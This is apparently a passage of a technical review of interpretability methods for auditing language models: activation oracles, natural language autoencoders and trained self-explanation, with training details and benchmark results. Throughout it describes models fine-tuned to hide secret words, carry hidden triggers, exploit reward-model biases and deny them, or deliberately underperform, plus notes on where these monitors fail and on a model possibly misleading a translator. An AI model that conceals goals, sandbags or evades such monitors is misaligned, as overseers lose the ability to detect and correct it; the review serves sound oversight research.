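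Even an open question can give the oracle a lot of information. For example, "What is the secret word in this text?" implies that there is a secret and that it is a word. Anthropic's summary of the activation oracle work lists a related limitation, that oracles can't answer questions nobody thinks to ask.

### Confident invention and the 2026 fixes

Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles, which they had not trained to express uncertainty, often guessed wrong. Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, tested four oracles and found accuracies between 17% and 65%. Asking an oracle to state its confidence may not help. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both answers shown.

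In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) try to reduce two common complaints about decoders, that they invent details and that they give answers too vague to be wrong. They attribute much of the problem to the LatentQA questions, which often ask for details that may be hard to recover from the activations and so could reward guessing. They replace these with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which splits a target model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part. Each question should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

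The same team built AObench, a set of tests for oracles. Its tasks include explaining why a model is about to backtrack in its reasoning and detecting sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Other tests measure how specific the answers are and how often they contain invented details. The team also tried to stop oracles from scoring well just by reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that.

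On a scale where zero means chance, the original training recipe scored 0.244. The new questions alone raised this to 0.310, and the full recipe reached 0.435. The full recipe also uses five neighbouring layers instead of one, trains on text the target model wrote, and doubles the strength of the injected activation. The new questions initially worsened the score for invented details, probably because more specific answers contain more that can be wrong. As the team added the other changes, the share that passed rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal and say that the oracles "still hallucinate frequently".

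Asking the oracle the same question repeatedly helped researchers identify correct answers. On Taboo, its answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of those were right. Only 19.4% of cases passed this filter, so it would give about 18 correct answers per 100 cases and discard roughly 28 others that were right. It also can't catch a wrong answer that the oracle gives every time.

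Some apparent failures come from how researchers score the answers. Qwen oracles tend to say "No" whatever the question, which held accuracy on one sycophancy task to 50%, no better than chance. But when one sycophantic and one ordinary case were compared at random, the sycophantic case had the higher probability of "Yes" 83% of the time. To use that signal, an overseer has to choose a probability threshold for raising an alarm, which normally takes labelled examples, as training a probe does. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on narrow tasks also consistently failed to beat simple probes.

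Training recipes are still changing. The recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, inserts activations from every layer of the target into the matching layers of the oracle, which removes the mismatch in depth. Of the training examples, 37.5% are about users, 37.5% are text prediction, and most of the rest ask for the target model's replies.

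### The limits of what researchers can label

Even with better data, these decoders can be trained only where researchers have some way of establishing what an activation encodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the core limitation of supervised decoders. For LatentQA, researchers know what the activation encodes because they wrote the instruction. For the yes-or-no questions, they have labels for the text. But nobody can supply a reliable answer to "What goal did this model acquire by accident during training?" for the training data.

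Training on text prediction or on Bauer and colleagues' new questions partly avoids this, because the answers come from what the model reads or writes. Such training can cover a plan that no researcher has thought of, if the plan shows up in the text. But if the model never acts on or mentions a belief, there is nothing to use as a label for it.

A decoder might still generalize from the properties it was trained on to ones that nobody can label. The Taboo results are encouraging because the oracle recovered words that only fine-tuning had put in the target model. But researchers could score those answers only because they had chosen the words. Labels also can't show whether a decoder reports what the target model represents, since one that works out the right answer itself scores just as well. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several details about a user but not that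 the user is Irish. An oracle could infer that the user is Irish and report it as something the model represents.

One alternative is to start from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which learns to describe activations without labelled answers because a second network has to rebuild each activation from its description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned one into a question-answering decoder by using the LatentQA questions in the last stage of training. Bauer and colleagues predict, but have not shown, that NLAs will be a better foundation for oracles than text prediction. They also suggest replacing the LatentQA questions with ones about topics that recur when an NLA describes the same activation many times. The labels would then come from the NLA, so the new oracle could inherit its mistakes.

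## Autoencoders that pass an activation through text

Nobody has correct descriptions of activations to compare against, so nobody can mark a new description right or wrong. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead tests whether a second network can rebuild the activation from the description alone, which a computer can check. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language announcement of the method, defines a good description as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the technical details the same day in May 2026, and a researcher named Chalnev independently arrived at a very similar design.

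An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through a restricted code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that without the restriction the network could just copy the input. The code is a short list of active features in a sparse autoencoder and a few short paragraphs of English in a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

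### The translator and the reconstructor

The translator starts as a complete copy of the target model. The researchers prompt it to act as an AI researcher and describe a vector's meaning in four or five snippets of text. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and they overwrite its embedding (the list of numbers that enters the first layer) with the activation *h*. The translator then writes a description *z*.

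These autoencoders use the same insertion step as Patchscopes and have the same difficulty with scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues multiply each activation by a fixed number, which in their open models makes it much longer than an ordinary embedding. They suspect, though they haven't studied it carefully, that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can use it. Their rule of thumb is to match the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer *h* came from.

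The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, but it stops at that layer. It reads the description inside a short prompt, and the researchers take its activation at the last token. As Šekrst and Geld explain, this activation and *h* lie in different regions of the same space, because *h* came from reading the original text instead of a description. A learned affine map therefore moves the reconstructor's activation into the region of *h*, which gives the rebuilt activation *ĥ*.

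Leaving out the upper layers makes the reconstructor about a third smaller. kitft's *NLA Models*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a 27-billion-parameter translator for Gemma 3 and a matching 19-billion-parameter reconstructor.

The reconstructor has no access to *h* or to the original text, so whatever it gets right must come from the description or from what it has learned about activations in general.

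### How the score works

Training minimises the expected squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

*L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²*

Here *R(z)* is the activation that the reconstructor builds from the description *z*. The average *E* runs over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions the translator might write for each one.

Researchers usually convert this error into the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the usual reconstruction score:

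*FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²*

The vector *h̄* is the mean activation, so the denominator, or baseline variance, is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always outputs *h̄*. A reconstructor with this same error scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1 before computing the error. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle *θ* between the two vectors:

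*‖h − ĥ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖ĥ‖² − 2 h·ĥ = 2(1 − cos θ)*

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses the same identity to write the training reward. The error is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 2 when they are perpendicular and 4 when they are opposite.

Suppose the baseline variance is 0.8 and the cosine between the original and rebuilt vectors averages 0.88. The squared error is 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24, and the score is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.70. At that cosine, the two vectors are still about 28 degrees apart.

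The score depends on the baseline variance as well as the angle. In a model whose activations are more similar to one another, the baseline variance might be 0.5, and the same cosine of 0.88 would give a score of only 0.52. A higher score for one target model than for another therefore doesn't necessarily mean its reconstructions are closer to the originals. Scores can also be negative. With a baseline of 0.8, reconstructions perpendicular to the originals would score 1 − 2/0.8 = −1.5.

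### Learning to write descriptions first

Training is unstable if both networks start as copies of the target model. The translator has not been trained on inputs where a late-layer activation replaces a token embedding, so its first descriptions are nonsense. In some early runs that started this way, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose.

The score could rise because *L* does not require the text to be readable English. The reconstructor learns from whatever the translator writes. If a meaningless string tends to appear for activations about cooking, the reconstructor can learn the connection, and the translator then gets a higher reward for producing that string again. Once the two models depend on such strings, a readable sentence could score worse than a meaningless one.

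Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*, a period of supervised training on descriptions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. It works as follows:

1. The researchers cut texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token.
2. Opus reads each shortened text and describes the four or five features that a language model would most need for predicting what comes next.
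3. The translator learns to produce Opus's description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description.

One text about a purge at the Korean court ended partway through a title, at "the Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name of the dynasty had to be completed, that the style was a formal chronicle, and that an account of the next day's cabinet meeting should follow. Its last item was about the final token, as the instructions required.

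After the warm start, the reconstruction score is typically 0.3 to 0.4. With the earlier example's baseline of 0.8, a score of 0.35 would correspond to a cosine of 0.74.

Opus uses the text, not the activation, to guess what a model might be processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They wanted the translator to start close to its eventual task, and they accept that this introduces unknown biases. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, so that Opus would not have to infer an assistant's motives. They did not study the effect carefully. The translator keeps at least one trace of the warm start throughout the later training, which is Opus's format of short paragraphs under bold headings.

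### Training the pair together

The two networks then train together on new activations, without descriptions from Opus. At each step, the translator writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one. Ordinary regression then adjusts the reconstructor's weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

The translator needs reinforcement learning because its output is text. Backpropagation can carry the reconstruction error back through the reconstructor, but not through the translator's choice of words. Reinforcement learning instead compares descriptions of the same activation and raises the probability of those that led to better reconstructions.

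The translator's objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the language it learned in the warm start:

*maximise E[r(h, z)] − β · D_KL(T ‖ T₀)*

The reward *r* is higher when the reconstruction error is lower. *T* is the current translator, and *T₀* is the translator just after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D_KL* measures how far *T*'s next-token probabilities have moved from those of *T₀*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours whatever *T₀* writes, so it can preserve ordinary language only because the warm start has already taught *T₀* to write it.

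In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set *β* to 0.01 when they trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B. They trained for 500 steps, each with 256 activations and eight descriptions per activation, which comes to about a million descriptions.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' runs, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 steps adds 0.1, going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about another 0.1. Their NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 finished between 0.6 and 0.8. In *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft reports a score of 0.752 for the open Qwen2.5-7B model on the mixture of chats and web text used in training.

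Writing quality declined steadily over training despite the penalty. This did not surprise Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, because they never rewarded good writing. Part of the decline may come from their use of the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. They originally used the logarithm because Gemma has a few extremely long activations that produced extreme errors, but scaling every activation to length 1 removed that problem. In informal experiments, dropping the logarithm slowed training but gave substantially more coherent text at the same reconstruction score.

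### Five tests with known answers

A better reconstruction score shows only that the descriptions have become more useful to the reconstructor. To find out whether readers also learn more from them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests around information they could expect an activation to contain. In each test, a grader works from the NLA's descriptions. The tests cover, among other things, user traits that the conversation implies, such as gender and occupation.

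One test uses a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square either always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the description should reveal which.

Performance on all five tests improved during training for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On the Classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The lower figure appears to be the translator's score right after the warm start. If so, learning to imitate Opus 4.5's descriptions had already produced nearly all of the final score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest other reasons for the small gain, such as a noisy test or an activation that lacks the needed information.

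The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four of the five tests, even though its reconstruction score was lower than those of the two Haiku NLAs throughout. The target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but a user can't rank NLAs for different models by reconstruction score alone.

The tests also can't show that an NLA reveals anything an overseer couldn't get by reading the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full text would do well on all five tests, and they use them only to compare NLAs with one another. Bazzani and Mossing add that the answer to the black-squares test, whether the squares mark correct answers, is a fact about the text.

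### Harder tests and longer training

Bazzani and Mossing changed the black-square test so that it tests for information about the model. The square marks the correct option on 30 questions and a wrong one on the 31st. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, the square may have misled it, or it may have made the same mistake without the square. The researchers remove the square and ask again to find out which. A judge model then reads a description of the activation at the last square and estimates whether that square caused the error.

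They also looked for knowledge that Qwen has but doesn't report well when asked. Qwen had to name the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English (one of nine languages), the period of an excerpt from a book written between 1700 and 1920, or the age group of a blog post's writer. With almost all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself.

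That result suggests that translation can bring out knowledge a model has but doesn't report, at least when the model is small. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the same texts without any activations. The descriptions would therefore add less on these questions for an overseer who has a strong model available.

Every test improved sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the results diverged while the reconstruction reward kept rising:

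| What the description should reveal | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model has learned to hide, or a concept the researchers injected | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused an error, or a blogger's age | Little change |
| How the model solved a maths problem, or a book's period | Declined |

The decline on maths is the most troubling for oversight. Qwen had to give its answer immediately, so any working happened inside the network, and a description was the only place a reader might have found it. (The judge accepted any plausible method, so even a good score would not prove that Qwen had used it.)

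Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the method may do little to help rebuild the activation. With a limited number of tokens, the translator can improve the reconstruction more by replacing that information with something else, such as wording from the text. Where scores stayed flat, the activation may contain little more to find. Scores on secret words and injected concepts kept rising, which suggests that more training on the existing objective still helps with some kinds of information. A developer who stops training at the best reconstruction score could therefore end up with a translator that is worse at its intended job.

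Vector arithmetic provides another way to test a translator against known answers. In many language models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies near the one for "queen". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests four released NLAs on 30,176 such word combinations. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, and almost none named the subtracted one. Where the third word's activation alone never produced the expected answer, the combined vector still did 77 to 82% of the time. No text had produced these combined vectors, so the translator must have been responding to the vectors themselves.

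### Dependence on the layer

An ordinary NLA learns to read one layer, and the choice of layer affects what it finds. The three Claude NLAs in the five tests read a layer two-thirds of the way through the target model. The released open NLAs use a similar depth: layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B, layers 32 and 41 for two sizes of Gemma 3, and layer 53 for Llama 3.3 70B.

An NLA that reads a layer two-thirds of the way through a model can miss information that an earlier layer reveals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had taught to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in training. Its habits included adding chocolate to recipes. An NLA reading a layer just before the midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model biases. NLAs reading the later layer often mentioned individual habits but not the reward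 models that connected them, so an auditor using only those NLAs would have missed the cause.

Bazzani and Mossing found something similar in six versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a secret word such as "moon" or "flag". Their translator was trained on activations from layer 24, but it revealed these words more reliably when given an activation from an early layer.

To fix this, they gave the translator 28 activations for the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35. The new version found more of the early-layer words and did about as well as the original or better on the other tests. It still had to rebuild only layer 24, since rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. This is a limitation, because the reward favours information from the other layers only if it helps to rebuild layer 24.

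### What it costs

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning raised the reconstruction score from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, a model less than a third the size, took 10 chip-hours.

Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The Claude NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than roughly that, or during large-scale training. Transcripts in real audits are often longer, so auditors have to choose which parts to translate. A probe or a sparse autoencoder can run on far more tokens.

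Averaging activations before translating them would reduce the number of descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that can read averages over as many as 256 tokens, but the best window length depends on what the auditor is looking for. A model's secret word shows up mostly at the start of its reply, so averaging in more tokens hides it. When Qwen made up a record that it could not retrieve, signs of the invention were spread fairly evenly across the made-up text, and averaging helped until the window became longer than that text.

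Developers can also save money by reusing an NLA. An auditor is likely to receive a fine-tuned copy of a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new NLA for each copy would cost more than the audit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that existing NLAs worked on lightly fine-tuned copies, and that reconstruction was noticeably worse only for the largest model.

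### Descriptions without questions

Unlike a supervised decoder, an NLA needs no labels, because training compares its reconstruction with the original activation. Researchers can therefore train it on activations that nobody understands. The warm start does depend on Opus's guesses, but after that, labels don't limit what a description can mention.

The user also doesn't have to ask an NLA a question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English, and NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought of a question that led them to this finding. They also argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence than an answer, because a question can suggest its own answer. An NLA gets the same prompt for every activation, so the prompt gives no such cue.

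This kind of autoencoder can still produce fabrications, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fabrications from question-answering decoders harder to recognise, because a decoder can build a false answer around the question. When they asked one such decoder about a model's response to a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names.

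The disadvantage is that the user can't direct an NLA to a particular property. A description contains whatever the translator has learned to include to help reconstruct the activation. An intention to deceive might change the activation only slightly, in which case leaving it out would barely affect the reconstruction score. A description that doesn't mention deception is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't planning any.

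The question-answering decoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made from the Opus 4.6 translator avoid this problem. They did better than a decoder with no earlier training on activations, but more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the version trained only with the warm start sometimes did better. Decoders first trained to predict nearby text often matched the NLA-based ones and took less compute to train. The NLA-based decoders were also sensitive to wording again, and their scores changed by as much as 10% when the researchers rephrased a question.

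## Models that explain their own internal states

An auditor who can talk to a model can ask it about itself, which is less work than training a second network. This is self-explanation, and it takes three forms. An auditor can ask a follow-up question, such as why a coding agent deleted a test. Researchers can also train a model to report facts about its own computation, or train an add-on that makes fine-tuned copies of a model state what the fine-tuning changed.

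Asking a model a follow-up question requires no access to its activations and no choice of layer or scale. But a model has learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts, so it can give a convincing account of its internal states without access to them. Lindsey looked for a way to tell real reports from invented ones in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

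### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's solution was to put a known state into the model and see whether the model could report it. To get a vector *v* for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The test prompt explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. From just before the question until the end of the reply, Lindsey changed the activations at one layer:

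*h′ = h + αv*

The number *α* sets the strength. The prompt never mentions bread, so the model can't get the answer from the text it was given.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the concept, since a model that had just written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer the injection from its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's production models never reported one.

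Success depended heavily on the layer, the injection strength and the prompt. It peaked at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Injecting at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injection. When Lindsey left the explanation out of the prompt and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the model appeared to detect something in just 2 of 50 trials.

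Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four conditions: the model's report must be accurate, the report must depend causally on the state it describes, the model must not have worked out the state by reading its own output, and it must have registered the state as its own before reporting it. The last condition excludes a model that begins "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" only because an injection has made that word more likely. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the models meet this condition.

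### Detecting a change without identifying it

Later experiments suggest that models are better at detecting that a concept was injected than at identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of usable responses and Llama in 32%. Neither reported one in any of 80 control runs. But the rate of correct identification did not exceed 14% at any layer.

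When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it, but they weren't. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess the concept. Some guesses are right because the injection makes the model more likely to talk about the concept.

Even the detection is less impressive than it seems. At one setting, the injections also led Qwen to answer yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen answered yes to the real question more often than that at the same layer, but at many other layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

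*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asked models whether the text, their "thoughts" or neither had been tampered with. The models did not reliably tell the two kinds of tampering apart, as one would expect if they detected only irregularity in general. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an internal change can still be introspection, provided that the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. Whichever view is right, a model that can report only that something is odd is of limited use to an overseer.

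Zou and colleagues used a stricter test. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or at none, and asked the model which token it was, if any. They scored only the first token of the answer, so no judge model had to interpret it. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right token 44 to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by guessing. The concepts tested were those that had done best in earlier calibration runs, so these figures probably overstate performance on concepts in general. Trivial changes also affected the models' answers. When the tokens were labeled with digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection in 87% of runs that had none.

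Random vectors of the same length did not produce correct locations, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain the result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) objects to this kind of control because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees.

A negative answer is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect how the developer trained the model to talk about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traced Gemma 3 27B's detection of injected vectors to two groups of features. One promotes "No" by default, and the other responds to the vectors and suppresses the first. When the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. They suspect training taught the model to deny having thoughts.

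The ability to tell injection from no injection also came from training. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, about 40% of its answers reported an injection, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Nobody designed that training to teach introspection, so a developer could presumably weaken the ability by accident too.

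### Training a model to explain its own computation

Researchers can also train this ability directly. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, and the model could also report concepts it had not seen in training. Explaining a decision, however, requires much more than naming an injected concept.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* gets closer by using experiments on the target model as an answer key. The researchers trained explainers to answer three kinds of question:

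- What kinds of input activate a given feature?
- How would the target's answer change if researchers replaced one of its activations with one from a different input?
- How would the answer change if researchers removed a hint from the prompt?

The first two require the researchers to insert a vector into the explainer's prompt, as SelfIE does. The question about the hint needs only text, so it is closest to an ordinary follow-up question.

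For that test, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions. They ran the target model with and without the hint, and chose examples so that the hint changed the answer in about half of them. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so its answers would usually have failed to show the hint's influence.

The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen and a copy of Llama to explain the same Qwen model. An answer counted as correct only if it got both the existence and the content of any change right:

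| Prediction about Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The study attributes Qwen's advantage to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. Similarity between the explaining model and the target is a simpler explanation for at least part of the advantage. When the target was Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier Llama 3 8B described its features as well as a copy of the target did, while Qwen did worse. A much larger Llama model also did worse, and first training a conversion between the two models' activations closed only part of the gap.

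The hint result has another possible explanation. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, so it would do better than Llama even without inspecting how Qwen reached its original answer. Lindsey calls this kind of ability self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states.

Whichever explanation is right, training made the answers far more accurate on questions that researchers could settle by experiment. Questions they can't settle have no labels to train on, and activation oracles have the same limit. The study warns that overseers could rely too much on self-explanations and that high-stakes uses need more rigorous checks.

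### Add-ons that describe fine-tuning

A model can sometimes describe what it learned from fine-tuning, even if it was never trained to describe itself. In an experiment that Lindsey reviews, researchers fine-tuned a model to make risky choices, and it then described its attitude to lotteries as risk-seeking. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make such reports reliable.

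They start with a model *M* and fine-tune many copies *M₁, M₂, …*, each with a known change *yᵢ*. They then train a single add-on *A*, a small set of weight adjustments that can be attached to any of the copies. Training minimises

*L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, Mᵢ + A)*,

where *q* is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" As in LatentQA, the loss falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. If this generalizes, the add-on should also work on a copy whose change nobody has described.

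In the main test, each copy brought up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the add-on on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. On Qwen3-4B, the add-on's descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the copy directly and 1.38 for a method that asked 20 ordinary questions and guessed from the replies. A second add-on, trained to state the headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22 on that task. Each add-on scored only about 1.2 on the other's task.

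In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training. They tested their add-on on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An auditing agent found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time when it could use the add-on, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The agent had ten guesses per model, which raised the success rate for every tool.

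They also tested the add-on with a copy of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models and to conceal this. When questioned, the copy reported having 2 of the biases without the add-on and 16 with it. It never stated the goal connecting them, which was to score well with reward models.

The add-on's main weakness is false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform, 33% of the responses described some form of deliberate underperformance, but so did 16% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours. On the original Llama model, which had no fine-tuning to describe, the add-on often described behaviours from its training set. Its reports also depend on which models it was trained on. Adding harmless role-play models to the training set cut its rate of correct descriptions on harmful AuditBench models from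 40.5% to 25.6%.

Some evidence suggests that the add-on draws out knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, adding a single trained vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct self-descriptions. One vector has little room to store facts about many behaviours, so most of the information probably came from the fine-tuned models.

### Follow-up questions compared with separate translators

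An overseer who wants to know why a model did something can ask it afterwards or translate an activation from the time of the decision. Asking takes fewer resources, and the model can draw on the whole conversation, whereas a translator usually receives activations from one or a few layers.

However, the model answers a follow-up question with new computation, and may draw conclusions it had not drawn when it acted. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) suggests how this could happen. Its Jacobian lens finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the direction in the model's activations that on average makes it more likely to write that word now or later. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage set in the past. When they asked for the next word, the model's answer matched the tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's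 top words. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage.

The first version of the task used the tense without putting the concept into a form the model could easily report. Similarly, asking an agent whether it suspected a test could create a suspicion that played no part in its earlier behaviour.

One of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's answer about itself can depend on its earlier internal state and still include an invented reason. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to reply "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into activations from before the forced word, the model often said it had meant to say the word and made up a false explanation for it. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect, so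 the model's answer apparently depended on its earlier activations.

A follow-up answer also depends on the model's honesty, and models in AuditBench had learned to deny their behaviours. A separate translator avoids part of this problem because the target model neither receives the question nor writes the answer. But the target could conceivably still mislead the translator by controlling its own activations. When Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept became stronger in their activations, though the experiment didn't test whether a model could use such control to mislead a translator.

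In exchange, the overseer has to accept the translator's own errors. The translator can invent details, give a false answer shaped by the question, or infer something the target model never represented. Neither method has a set of known correct answers for checking claims about a model's unspoken beliefs.

Trained self-explanation did better than the translators tested in AuditBench, but that benchmark measures whether a tool can find lasting behaviours that researchers added by fine-tuning, not which method better explains a single decision. Trained self-explanation also loses some of the advantage of using the same network, because the add-on changes the model that is answering. Goel and colleagues warn that the add-on could interfere with the change it is supposed to describe.

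### What a model may be unable to put into words

Even an honest model might be able to report only a small part of what its activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation with a few of their lens directions and found that the directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. For vectors representing single concepts, the median was 6 to 7%.

They then tested whether the model used this small part to report a concept. They told the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it, and swapped the chosen sport for another in its activations. Swapping only the part that the lens captures put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping only the rest, adjusted to the same size. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the part that the lens captures.

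The percentages of variance don't show that a model can't report 90% of what it knows, because variance doesn't measure information and the basic lens covers only single-token concepts. The lens is also built from effects on the model's output, so some connection with verbal report is guaranteed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant but cautions against reading too much into after-the-fact analysis. The swap test is better evidence because both parts came from a vector for the same concept, but only one had much effect on what the model reported.

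Hidden triggers may be harder to report. Goel and colleagues trained another add-on to state the three-digit code that released each hidden topic. It failed on all 100 test copies of each of five models, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that a model can report a hidden behaviour by partly activating it, but would have to run its trigger detector in reverse to report the trigger.

Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input (a hash) matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it can print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so can be practically impossible, because hash functions are designed to be hard to reverse. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly speculation, and that finding triggers may not be inherently harder than finding behaviours.

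Shenoy and colleagues saw a similar gap in nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With their add-on, most of the models revealed at least once that they would comply, but none mentioned the cipher. The researchers explain this gap differently, saying that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages and that fine-tuning had trained the models only on the replies.

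Switching to a separate translator might not help. If the trigger is absent from the input, the activations may contain no sign of it, and the information stays in the weights. An auditor could find Goel and colleagues' triggers by trying all 1,000 codes, but only after learning that the triggers are three-digit codes.

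## Whether the text comes from the target model or from the translator

Suppose a target model reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and a researcher asks an activation oracle which country this person comes from. The oracle correctly answers "Pakistan". It could give this answer either because the target had linked the name with Pakistan and the oracle read that link from the activations, or because the oracle recovered only the name and made the guess most people would make.

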